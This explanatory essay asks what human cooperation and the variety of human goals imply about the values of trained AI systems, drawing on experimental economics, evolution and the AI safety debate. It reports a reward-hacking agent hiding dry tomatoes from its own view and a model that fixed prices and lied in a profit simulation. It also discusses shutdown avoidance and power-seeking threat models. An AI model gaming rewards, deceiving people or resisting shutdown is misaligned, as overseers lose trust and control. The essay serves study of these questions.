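# What human cooperation and the variety of human goals tell us about trained AI systems

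## What is being inferred from people to trained AI systems

Most people keep their agreements, help strangers in small ways and don't want to rule over anyone. Their goals also vary widely. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers disagree about whether any of this bears on the systems that companies are now building. Some take human conduct as a reason to expect that AI systems will also be tolerable, or even kind, once they are much more capable than people. Others think that human conduct has causes that a machine need not share. The trait in question is *prosociality*, the disposition to help, cooperate with or spare others at some disadvantage to oneself.

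The disagreement comes up whenever a new system proves both capable and well behaved. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and was surprised that it was so capable yet still friendly and willing to accept correction. This raises the question of how far such behavior should lower one's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still expects ruthless systems, wrote a dialogue on the question in February 2026, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In it, a fictional optimist points out that the only minds anyone has met are humans and language models, and that almost none of them are ruthless. Byrnes replies by asking how one would pick a random mind, since minds "don't just appear out of nowhere".

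Both speakers accept the observation about people and today's models. They disagree about which other systems it carries over to.

### Base rates and reference classes

The optimist is using a *base rate*, the frequency of a trait in some group, as a first estimate for a new case. The group is called the *reference class*.

In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the example of a textbook he was writing with a team. As *The outside view*, by Collins, tells the story, his colleague Seymour gave much the same estimate for the book as everyone else on the team. Moments later, Kahneman asked Seymour how other teams with similar projects had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Seymour also thought their own team was slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

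The right comparison group was fairly obvious in that story, but often it isn't. The logician John Venn described this problem in 1876, in a passage that the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces. If eight in ten men aged fifty live eleven more years, we could give John Smith, who is fifty, an eight in ten chance of doing the same. But if Smith is also a coal miner whose parents both lived to ninety, he belongs to other groups with their own survival rates, and nothing about him settles which rate to use. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a version of the problem also arises for people who treat probability as a degree of belief, not only for those who define it as a frequency.

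Like Smith, a future AI system can be placed in more than one class. It belongs with humans and chatbots in the class of minds that can hold a conversation, and it may also belong with chess programs in the class of software trained to maximise a score. Nobody expects kindness to be equally common in both classes. Choosing between them, or rejecting both, requires knowing something about how such systems are made.

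### How developers train an AI system

The AI systems most people now use are built on large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks, programs with a vast number of adjustable internal connections, and they learn to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides their training into two main stages.

In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples, most of them pieces of human writing, through the network and adjust its connections to improve its predictions of what comes next. Good prediction requires much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a quarrel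 on a web forum, it needs some representation of what the participants believe and want.

The result is a base model, which will continue any document, useful or not. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent. They show it examples of good responses and apply *reinforcement learning* (RL), which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check on whether code works or a mathematical answer is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data.

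This shift matters to the dispute because pretraining teaches a network to imitate what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, even if no person has ever done it. In the extreme case, which Marks and colleagues also discuss, networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random connections and with no human games to copy.

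The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the score. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) retells an example in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head. The rule counted only the dry tomatoes the agent could see, so this scored well even though the designers wanted the tomatoes watered. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes treats the human brain as having a reward function too, made up of dozens of innate drives. For example, pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. Much of the disagreement is about whether some of these drives make people care about each other.

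### Consequentialist agents and instrumental convergence

Here, a *consequentialist agent* is one that picks its actions by searching for whatever best brings about some future outcome. (The word has a different meaning in ethics.) Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had to run a business to maximise profits. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Both are ways to increase profit, so an agent that judges actions only by their effect on profit has no reason to avoid them. A system that predicts what a decent shopkeeper would do and then does it would avoid them, because the shopkeeper would. The episode alone doesn't show which process produced the model's behaviour, since a model imitating an unscrupulous trader might have done the same things.

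*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. In the standard statement of the idea, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. The usual illustration is a robot whose only goal is to bring someone coffee. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the line that usually accompanies it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nobody gave the robot the goal of surviving, but being switched off would stop it from bringing the coffee, so it has a reason to avoid that. Gaining resources and information, keeping one's options open and protecting one's present goals from being altered would also help with almost any goal. Tarsney groups many of these under the heading of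 power.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused in arguing that any capable agent will try to take over. The first is that power would help with most goals. The second is that agents will in fact pursue power, which doesn't follow automatically from the first, because an agent may care about other things that pursuing power would damage. The third is that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and predictions of catastrophe depend on it.

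Tarsney makes the first step precise by considering an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. The agent's final goals are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no set of goals. Anything such an agent is more likely than not to pursue is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney shows that power is one under several definitions of "power". But in many situations, one can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing what the agent wants. The ranking becomes more informative when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach.

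The random draw in this definition represents what we would assume about an agent's goals if we knew nothing about where they came from. Anyone who argues from people to AI systems is in effect giving a reason to replace that assumption with a better-informed one.

### Three arguments from the human case

People offer three such reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all start from the fact that humans are mostly decent.

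**The argument from learning.** Newborns don't care about famine relief or the neighbour's dog. Many adults do, through some mixture of innate drives and years of experience. So at least one learning process produces agents who care about others for those others' own sake, including others too weak to help them in return, and researchers can study how it works. A few clear cases are enough for the argument, even if most people aren't kind. But it also requires that the parts of human learning responsible for the caring have some counterpart in the training of machines, or that engineers could supply one. How hard that would be depends on which parts they are. If the caring comes mostly from experience, the right training data might be enough. If it depends on a few peculiar innate rewards, someone has to find out what those are and build something equivalent.

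In the **argument from sampling**, humanity is one draw from the set of all minds that evolution or engineering might produce. The argument hardly depends on how people came to be kind. They are at least slightly kind, in that they will give up a very small share of their resources for what much weaker creatures want. If even slight kindness were extremely rare among minds, it would be odd to find it on the first draw, so perhaps it is not so rare. This applies to AI systems only if they come from the same set as people, or from one that resembles it in the relevant way, which is Venn's problem again. The draw must also not have been chosen because it was kind. Finally, there is only one draw, because all eight billion people share a single evolutionary history and can't be counted separately.

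**The argument from inheritance.** On this view, language models behave somewhat like people because they learned to predict what people write. Pretraining gives a model the ability to simulate many human-like characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, holds a similar view. Because the likeness is copied, the model would not have to learn the way a child does. The argument does require pretraining to capture people's motives as well as their phrasing. It also requires post-training to select among the simulated characters instead of building a new goal-seeker from scratch, and the selected character to keep governing the system's behavior in situations that no human text describes. The character also has to be good, which the training data doesn't guarantee. In *The Adolescence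 of Technology*, Amodei worries about the many science-fiction stories in that data in which AIs rebel against humanity.

These arguments are separate, since evidence against one can leave another intact. If the first superhuman system learned entirely by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, without any human text, the argument from inheritance would not apply to it, but the other two would be about as strong as before. If human kindness turned out to depend on an odd brain circuit that evolved once, by luck, the argument from sampling would be weaker, and the argument from learning would not apply until engineers could rebuild the circuit. The argument from inheritance would be unaffected, because a model can learn from kind people's writing to act as they do without sharing whatever made them kind.

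The same separation affects how one counts the evidence. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue lists humans and language models as two examples of minds that are not ruthless. But if the models behave well because they imitate humans, they are not independent evidence about what other possible minds would be like.

### Three senses of goal diversity

The variety of human goals is a separate consideration in the debate. "Diversity" here can mean variation within one mind, between people, or between AI systems.

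Thorstad uses bank robbery to illustrate variation within one mind. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. When an agent has many goals, some can restrain others, and at least one is more likely to be kind. Amodei makes a related criticism of the classic picture of a power-seeking AI, which he says assumes that a model focuses on a single, coherent, narrow goal.

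People also differ in their goals. One person wants children, while another wants to study astronomy alone. This variety comes up in arguments about how widely the results of a single learning process can differ, and about whether people with different aims keep one another in check.

Differences between AI systems would matter for a similar reason if one hoped that some systems would restrain others. But such differences are hard to predict from the human case because of how AI systems are made. Amodei expects that a developer will be able to run millions of instances of one trained model at once, on unrelated tasks or all together. Post-training may also narrow a model's range. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found that alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, reduces the model's conceptual diversity.

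Evidence that individuals have different goals is not evidence that any one of them has many goals, or vice versa. In a town where one resident cares only about stamps, another only about chess and a third only about clean water, the residents differ greatly, but each has a single goal. If one person with a hundred conflicting wishes were copied a million times, the copies would all have the same set of wishes. So the fact that people differ doesn't show that an AI system will have many goals at once. Nor would finding competing preferences in a model show that its copies would disagree about anything important. Each human being is the product of a separate run of the learning process, with different genes and a different childhood, whereas a million instances of one model come from a single run. Models from rival companies come from separate runs, though they learn from much of the same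 text.

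## How cooperative people are and how much their goals vary

Economists have measured human kindness mostly by giving people small sums of money and watching what they do with it. The simplest design is the *dictator game*. One person, the dictator, gets a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis pooled about 25 years of these experiments. Across them, 64 percent of dictators gave something, and the average dictator gave 28 percent of the money.

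The average depends heavily on the set-up. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues kept even the experimenter from knowing who had given what, giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52 percent. Giving also drops if dictators can take money from the other person, as Zhang and Ortmann found when they re-analyzed Engel's data in 2014. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce Engel's work, includes their result. Grech et al. point out that researchers have used the name "dictator game" for three different procedures, including one in which everybody gives and receives at once, and that people seem to give different amounts under each. The 28 percent is therefore an average over quite different situations, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a new one as if it were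 a fixed human trait.

### A public goods game in numbers

A dictator game only transfers money, but a lot of human cooperation creates something, because people put effort or money into a shared project that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Experimenters study this with the *public goods game*. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes a simple version in which four students get $5 each, and each privately puts any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each gave.

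A dollar in the pot therefore becomes two dollars, of which each student gets 50 cents. The person who gave the dollar has lost 50 cents, and the other three have gained $1.50 between them. One student's earnings look like this:

| What the other three do | The student gives $5 | The student gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All three give $5 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| Two give $5, one gives nothing | $7.50 | $10.00 |
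| None gives anything | $2.50 | $5.00 |

Giving costs the student $2.50 in every row, so a student who wants only money should keep the $5 whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, each goes home with $5 instead of the $10 each would have had if all had given. The same conflict arises whenever a contributed dollar returns less than a dollar to the giver but more than a dollar to the group.

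According to Ledyard, groups in games like this one usually contribute between 40 and 60 percent of what they could, which is far from both the selfish prediction and full cooperation. Some people give everything, some give nothing and others give something in between.

Contributions then tend to fall if the group keeps playing. They dropped from 50 percent to 9 percent in an early experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott, and from 68 percent to 8 percent in one by Kim and Walker. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments that started with average contributions of 40 to 60 percent. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

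Contributions fall more steeply when cooperating costs more. Isaac, Walker and Thomas tested two rates of return over ten rounds. When each token in the pot paid its giver back 0.3 of a token, contributions dropped from 43 to 17 percent. When it paid back 0.75, they hardly fell within the ten rounds, from 60 to 57 percent.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, explain the decline by the fact that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. Even a small bias of this kind can produce most of a collapse in contributions. If everyone starts at ten tokens and then gives nine-tenths of the previous round's average, they are giving fewer than four tokens each by round ten, without anyone discovering that they are selfish or deciding to stop cooperating.

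Cooperation also depends on conditions unrelated to character. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups. Contributions were higher when participants could talk to each other, when the same people stayed together and when the personal return was larger. They were lower among people who had played before and in groups where some members started with more money than others. In an experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, discussing the dilemma raised the share of people who contributed from 31 percent to 71 percent.

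### Cooperation when people can punish

Fehr and Gächter also ran their own experiment with 112 students. The students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and each member of the group earned 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. The students played ten rounds of this ordinary game. In another ten rounds, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

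The students contributed much more when they could punish each other. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the final round, the figures were 3.2 and 18.2. One group of four gave nothing in its last round without punishment and all 80 of its tokens in its last round with it. If everyone wanted only money, this extra stage would have changed nothing. Punishing costs tokens and earns none, so nobody would do it in the last round. Knowing that, nobody would do it in the round before, and so on back to the start.

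The students also punished heavily. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to destroy about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Students punished even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, which left the punisher almost no chance of benefiting if the target behaved better later. In those groups, punishment raised the average contribution from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens. This behavior fits the definition of prosociality because the punisher pays to discipline a stranger and the stranger's future partners benefit, although people wouldn't usually call it kindness.

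The same students gave almost nothing under one rule and almost everything under another, so anyone who wants to apply a base rate for human cooperation to another kind of mind has to choose which of those rounds to take it from.

### Differences between societies, and the lost wallets

Most participants in these experiments were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, and colleagues took a related game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers in a typical experiment offer about 40 percent. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Purely selfish people would make tiny offers and accept them. No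 society played this way, but how far they departed from it varied widely.

One proposed explanation is that trading with strangers teaches people to deal fairly with them. *Social preferences across different populations* discusses the pattern that offers in both ultimatum and dictator games are higher where market integration is higher. Engel's meta-analysis seems to point the other way, since dictator-game players in less developed countries gave more, so the direction of the effect is unsettled. Both results suggest that upbringing and institutions shape how much people give, in addition to whatever all humans have in common.

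The people in all these games know they are in an experiment. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe*, avoided this by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station that the wallet had been lying in the street, asked the employee to deal with it and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

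Employees contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. The researchers asked 279 leading economists to predict the results, and the economists expected almost no change. Members of the public expected honesty to fall as the sum grew.

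People seem to return lost wallets for two reasons. The first appears to be concern for the owner. A wallet containing a key, which is valuable only to the owner, was about 9 percentage points more likely to be returned than one with the same money and no key. The second is how people see themselves, and this motive can grow stronger as the temptation increases. In surveys, people said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing.

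The results are encouraging, but roughly half of the owners whose wallets contained money never heard from anyone. Rates for individual countries ranged from 14 to 76 percent. Scientific American noted that the people tested were staff at institutions, so the study doesn't show what passers-by do with a wallet they find on the street.

### How common psychopathy is

People with psychopathy are usually cited as the exception to the claim that humans care about each other. The term covers both callous traits (little empathy or guilt, and a readiness to lie and manipulate) and impulsive, antisocial ones. Estimates of how many people have it depend on the test. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the rate among adults in the general population at 4.5 percent across all tests combined, and at 1.2 percent with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which many clinicians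 regard as the standard.

The gap exists partly because psychopathic traits come in degrees, so researchers have to pick a cut-off. Narcissism, the enjoyment of cruelty and a cynical willingness to use people also come in degrees, and people who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Single questions can produce much larger numbers than any diagnosis. In one online survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering along with them. The respondents had chosen to take a test about dark personality traits, so they may not be typical, and some who agreed were presumably thinking of a person who had wronged them.

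Even at the low estimate, about one adult in 80 has psychopathy, which is tens of millions of people. But psychopathy can't account for most of the selfish behavior in the experiments. Around three-quarters of participants gave nothing in the final round of a public goods game, which is many times higher than any estimate of the rate of psychopathy. Nearly all of these free riders must have been ordinary people who would behave decently in other circumstances.

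Free riding is also very different from wanting to dominate others. The games measure whether people share, contribute and punish. Someone may keep $5 in an envelope game without wanting power, or give generously while wanting a lot of it. So these data are much stronger evidence that most people cooperate than that few people seek to rule.

### Variation in what people want

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90 percent of the world's population. Gallup's interviewers asked 12 questions that Falk and colleagues had chosen because the answers predicted behavior in experiments with real money. To measure altruism, for example, they asked how willing people were to give to good causes, and how much of a 1,000-euro windfall (or a comparable local sum) they would donate.

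Falk and colleagues then split the variation in each trait into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country.

| Trait | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Returning favors | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Taking revenge and punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

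Country averages do differ. For altruism, the difference was statistically significant in 80 percent of country pairs. But knowing someone's nationality tells you little about how generous or patient that person is. Two Brazilians drawn at random differ nearly as much as two people drawn from anywhere in the survey. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, because some respondents answered carelessly or would have answered differently a week later. But some of it reflects real differences between people, because their answers also correlated with how much they saved, gave to charity and helped strangers.

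Falk and colleagues also found that people who rated themselves as good at mathematics tended to be more altruistic, more trusting and more willing to return favors. This is weak evidence that intelligence makes minds kinder, because people rated their own ability, and because humans span only a narrow range of ability and all share the same basic drives.

The survey is good evidence that people differ in how strongly they hold six dispositions that everyone has to some degree. It doesn't capture the full variety of human goals, because of two people with identical scores, one might devote their life to beekeeping and the other to the priesthood. It also doesn't measure how many competing goals any one person has.

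### Five explanations of why cooperation evolved

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, so it is puzzling that people help others even when it leaves the helpers worse off. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had language models play games like those above. Their paper, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*, lists five mechanisms that sustain human cooperation, taken from a 2006 paper by the biologist Martin Nowak.

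**Kin selection** works through shared genes. Let *c* be the cost of an act to the helper and *b* its benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Let *r* be relatedness, the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common descent. A gene for helping can spread if

*rb* > *c*

Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so natural selection favors a sacrifice for a brother if he gains more than twice what the person making it loses. A first cousin, with an *r* of 1/8, has to gain more than eight times as much as that person loses.

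**Direct reciprocity** needs no relatedness, only repeated meetings. Suppose two individuals can each do the other a favor every time they meet, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. On average they will then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times. If both always return favors, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat who accepts the first favor and never gives one gets *b* once and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. Returning favors is the better policy if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to

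*w* > *c*/*b*

If the giver of a favor loses a third of what the receiver gains, the chance that they meet again must be above one in three for trading favors to be worthwhile.

With **indirect reciprocity**, third parties reward people who help others. They are more willing to help someone they have heard is helpful, so helpers with a good reputation can receive enough to make up for what they gave up by helping, as long as other people find out about it. **Network reciprocity** depends on who meets whom. If individuals deal mostly with their neighbors, cooperators can form clusters and mainly benefit each other, while cheats at the edge have few cooperators to exploit. In **group selection**, cheats do better than cooperators inside any one group, but groups with many cooperators grow faster or displace other groups. Cooperation spreads if the second effect is stronger.

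These theories explain how a disposition could have spread, not what a helper is thinking. A parent comforting a child isn't multiplying *r* by *b*. People also act on these dispositions when the original benefit is missing. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished people they would probably never play with again, and hotel clerks wrote to wallet owners who were unrelated to them and could do nothing for them in return.

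Still, the mechanisms only produce such dispositions under certain conditions. In direct reciprocity, the calculation above favors helping only if the partner has something worth giving and can withhold it. If one side can simply take what it wants, the calculation no longer favors helping. Most of the experiments roughly match the conditions under which reciprocity works. Players of public goods games usually start with equal sums, and in Zelmer's data even dividing the starting money unequally lowered contributions. Any of Fehr and Gächter's students could punish any other at the same price.

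The dictator game comes closer to one-sided power, since the recipient can do nothing. But the dictator controls perhaps $10 for a few minutes, and gives half as much when the choice is hidden from the experimenter. In the wallet study, however, security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in lost-property law explained little of what the employees did, so fear of getting caught can't be the main reason they were honest. The employees still had to answer to bosses, colleagues and police in the rest of their lives, and stealing $94 would not have changed that. None of the participants in these studies had escaped other people's power to resist or punish them, so their behavior is weak evidence about what people do once nobody can stop them.

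## The case from how people learn to care

In 2022, AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made the argument from learning. They thought their field had paid too little attention to people, the one clear case of generally intelligent beings that come to care about others. Researchers may not know how this happens, but they know that it does, whereas they don't know whether most proposals for making an AI system care about people would work.

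Pope and Nora Belrose took the idea further in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length and disputes much of it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

### Diamonds, dogs and aircraft

Turner's main example is an old puzzle in AI safety about how to build a machine that wants the world to contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond seemed a convenient choice because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. People working on the puzzle imagined an idealized mathematical agent and tried to write that definition into its goal. But if the goal refers to atoms and the machine then adopts a better theory of physics in which atoms are no longer basic, the definition may no longer match anything, and nobody can say what the machine would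 do next.

Human understanding of physics has already changed in that way, and people who liked diamonds kept liking them. Turner argues that because some people do care about diamonds, there must be a complete causal explanation of how their genes and experiences led them to care. There may be no such explanation for the idealized agent. Turner would therefore start with people and ask which reward circuits had to fire, how often, and which concepts a person needed first.

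The argument works as well with dogs as with diamonds, and dogs avoid the objection that people want diamonds because of clever marketing, not because they love the carbon lattice. Imagine a dog owner with two buttons. One makes the dog happy but leaves the owner believing that it is miserable, and the other does the reverse. Most owners would press the first, because they care about the dog and not about feeling reassured. By contrast, the agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes had learned to produce the reassuring signal. Anyone who wants a machine that cares about people themselves would like to know how owners came to care about their dogs.

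As critics replied, AI systems won't undergo the evolutionary pressures that made humans kind, but they may not need to. Aircraft fly without having undergone the pressures that made birds fly. Pope points out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles that keep birds up also work for machines that carry far more. While other inventors were thinking about something like a ship's rudder, Wilbur Wright watched birds and concluded that they roll into a turn by changing the angle of their wing tips. The Wright brothers then reproduced the roll with wings that twisted.

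The comparison with flight is a good answer to the claim that only evolution could produce caring. It is less helpful for judging how hard the engineering will be. The Wrights could copy the one feature of birds that mattered and ignore the rest. Nobody yet knows whether caring also has a part that can be copied on its own, or whether it depends on many other things about being human.

### Why a lifetime, and not evolution, is the comparison

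Pessimists often use evolution as a warning. Natural selection favored one thing, leaving copies of one's genes, but the humans it produced invented contraception. They argue that if such a long and consistent process failed to make humans want what it selected for, AI training might fail in the same way.

Pope replies that this confuses evolution with learning. Selection acted on genes, which specify a learning process and the innate rewards that guide it. A person's values develop through that learning process as they experience the world. Once a person's genes and surroundings are fixed, evolution has no further influence on what they end up wanting. Training an AI system resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution, because training directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, much as experience adjusts a brain. Both the network and the brain also have vastly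 more adjustable parts than a genome.

Evolution also never had a chance to make people care about genetic fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so nobody could care about it, and selection can't favor a trait that never appears. Early humans did think about food, children and friends, and people today care about all of these. By contrast, human welfare comes up constantly in the text a language model is trained on.

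In judging how training shapes a mind's values, Pope once gave roughly 60 percent of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4 percent to evolution and 36 percent to other sources, including economics and machine learning experiments. Pope later shifted much of the weight toward machine learning.

On this account, people's learned values don't simply track reward. If pressing a button gave you perfect bliss but also killed someone in your family, you would probably refuse to press it. Values that formed earlier can resist a new and larger reward. Human learning also leaves people with many goals at once. In the debate over *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope applied this to a test proposed by Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, of building an AI that duplicates a strawberry. Pope would let a system form many general goals, as people do, and then direct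 it to the strawberry, rather than start with a mind that has this single aim.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, extended the criticism to predictions that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outpace its good conduct, as human abilities went beyond anything evolution had prepared for. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. A rejoinder, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to rejecting evolution entirely as evidence. If fully explaining one historical case made it useless as evidence about anything else, most arguments from reference classes would also fail.

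That seems right, but a precedent is weaker evidence about a new case that lacks the precedent's known causes. A more awkward problem for Pope is that we can leave evolution out of the explanation only if we take a person's learning process and reward circuitry as given, and evolution built both. A developer who trains an AI system has to get the reward from somewhere else.

### Developers in the place of the reward system

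"AI is easy to control" argues that parents have only crude tools for raising kind children. They can set an example, praise and punish, but they can't directly adjust the connections in a child's brain. The brain's own reward circuitry comes closer to doing that. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes inborn signals that direct people's attention to the faces, voices and behavior of their peers, which helps them learn language and social skills. Similar signals teach some chicks to follow the parents they depend on for food.

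Developers can also directly change the connections inside a neural network. They usually do this by *gradient descent*, in which a training program calculates which small change to each of the network's billions of connections would improve the score, then makes all of those changes together. Pope and Belrose therefore write that "we are the innate reward system", with better access to the network than the brain's reward system has to the brain. Developers also choose all of the network's input. Unlike parents, they can reset the network to an earlier state and repeat a test thousands of times.

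The essay calls AI systems "white boxes" for this reason, and the phrase has caused a lot of confusion. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on in it. Pope answered that the essay makes no such claim. Gradient descent gives finer control than outside pressure even when the person using it has no idea how the network works. (A child's reward circuitry doesn't understand the child either.)

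The blog post *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI* spells out a step that the essay leaves implicit. Its author no longer endorses the post, but the step is still useful. Genes can't directly encode "be kind to your friends", because the brain has to learn what a friend is, and genes have no access to what it will learn. They can only supply a weak initial bias and some fairly simple reward rules. Even so, nearly everyone develops empathy for friends, parental feelings and a wish to retaliate when harmed. If such limited tools produce these traits so regularly, AI developers with better tools should do at least as well.

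This argument depends on precision being the main difficulty, and Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, described a case in which it isn't. Suppose that during training, people pressed a thumbs-up button exactly when the system had made them happy. A system that cares about people's happiness and one that cares about the button would get identical scores, so the scores would give gradient descent no basis for favoring either. Some other tendency of the network would determine which one emerged, and Marks didn't think it obvious that it would be the good one. Developers could therefore have exact control over billions of connections without knowing which system they had made.

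Soares raised a related objection, that a capable AI will certainly be able to work out what people want but may not care. Pope replied that the essay is about what a network learns to *act on*, and that human values are easy for a network to pick up and connect to its decisions. Pope therefore expected training to produce an aligned system before one able to destroy civilization. This is a claim about the order in which networks learn things, so experiments could in principle test it, but neither Soares nor Pope cited any.

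### Equal power and missing base rates

Some critics accept that people learn to care but doubt that the same process would work for AI systems. People grow up among others about as strong as they are, who can refuse, retaliate or walk away. A child who could destroy anyone who got in the way might never learn to consider other people. Marks adds that AI systems will probably deal with many other AI systems, so if living among equals is what teaches minds to care, they might learn to care about each other but not about us.

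Pope replies that nobody understands the mechanism well enough to say that equality is essential to it. Some people care a great deal about animals. Vegans give up food they may enjoy for the sake of creatures that can never thank or punish them. Most people aren't vegans, but engineers would be trying to reproduce the process behind the best cases, not the average of a civilization.

The vegans do show that people who already feel concern can extend it to the powerless. They are weaker evidence about how concern starts, because they all grew up among people who could say no to them.

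Another objection is that an existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, but they give no reason to expect that an arbitrary heavy object will. Turner accepts this, and explicitly declines to argue that because things have turned out well with people and dogs, they will probably turn out well with a slightly superhuman AI. The aim is to find out how people's values form and then use that knowledge. The large differences between people even help with this. If nearly the same learning process makes one person devoted to strangers and another callous, comparing the two may show which factors matter.

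So the objection does little damage to a research program, but it seriously weakens a forecast like the 1 percent figure. That forecast depends on the further claim that developers' methods already resemble the human process in the ways that matter, or are better, and the thumbs-up button is a reason to doubt that.

### Whether people's conduct can be surprisingly good

A commenter on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI* objected to the post's claim that the brain's reward system is impressively reliable at giving people human values. The commenter argued that we learn what human values are by watching what people do. If people behaved differently, we would infer different values and still find that nearly everyone had them.

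The same critic noticed that almost any finding could count as a success. A common good trait, like empathy, can be taken as evidence that the process worked, and a rare bad one, like psychopathy, as an exception. Laziness is common and somewhat bad, but people come to see it as normal, so they don't count it as a failure. A common and terrible trait would have wrecked any society that had it, so we would be unlikely to see one.

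The post's author answered that the claim concerns what happens inside the brain, and draws on neuroscience and machine learning as well as behavior. It could turn out false, for instance if removing the innate rewards left people's values unchanged. The claim is therefore testable, but being testable doesn't show that the reward system had a target and hit it.

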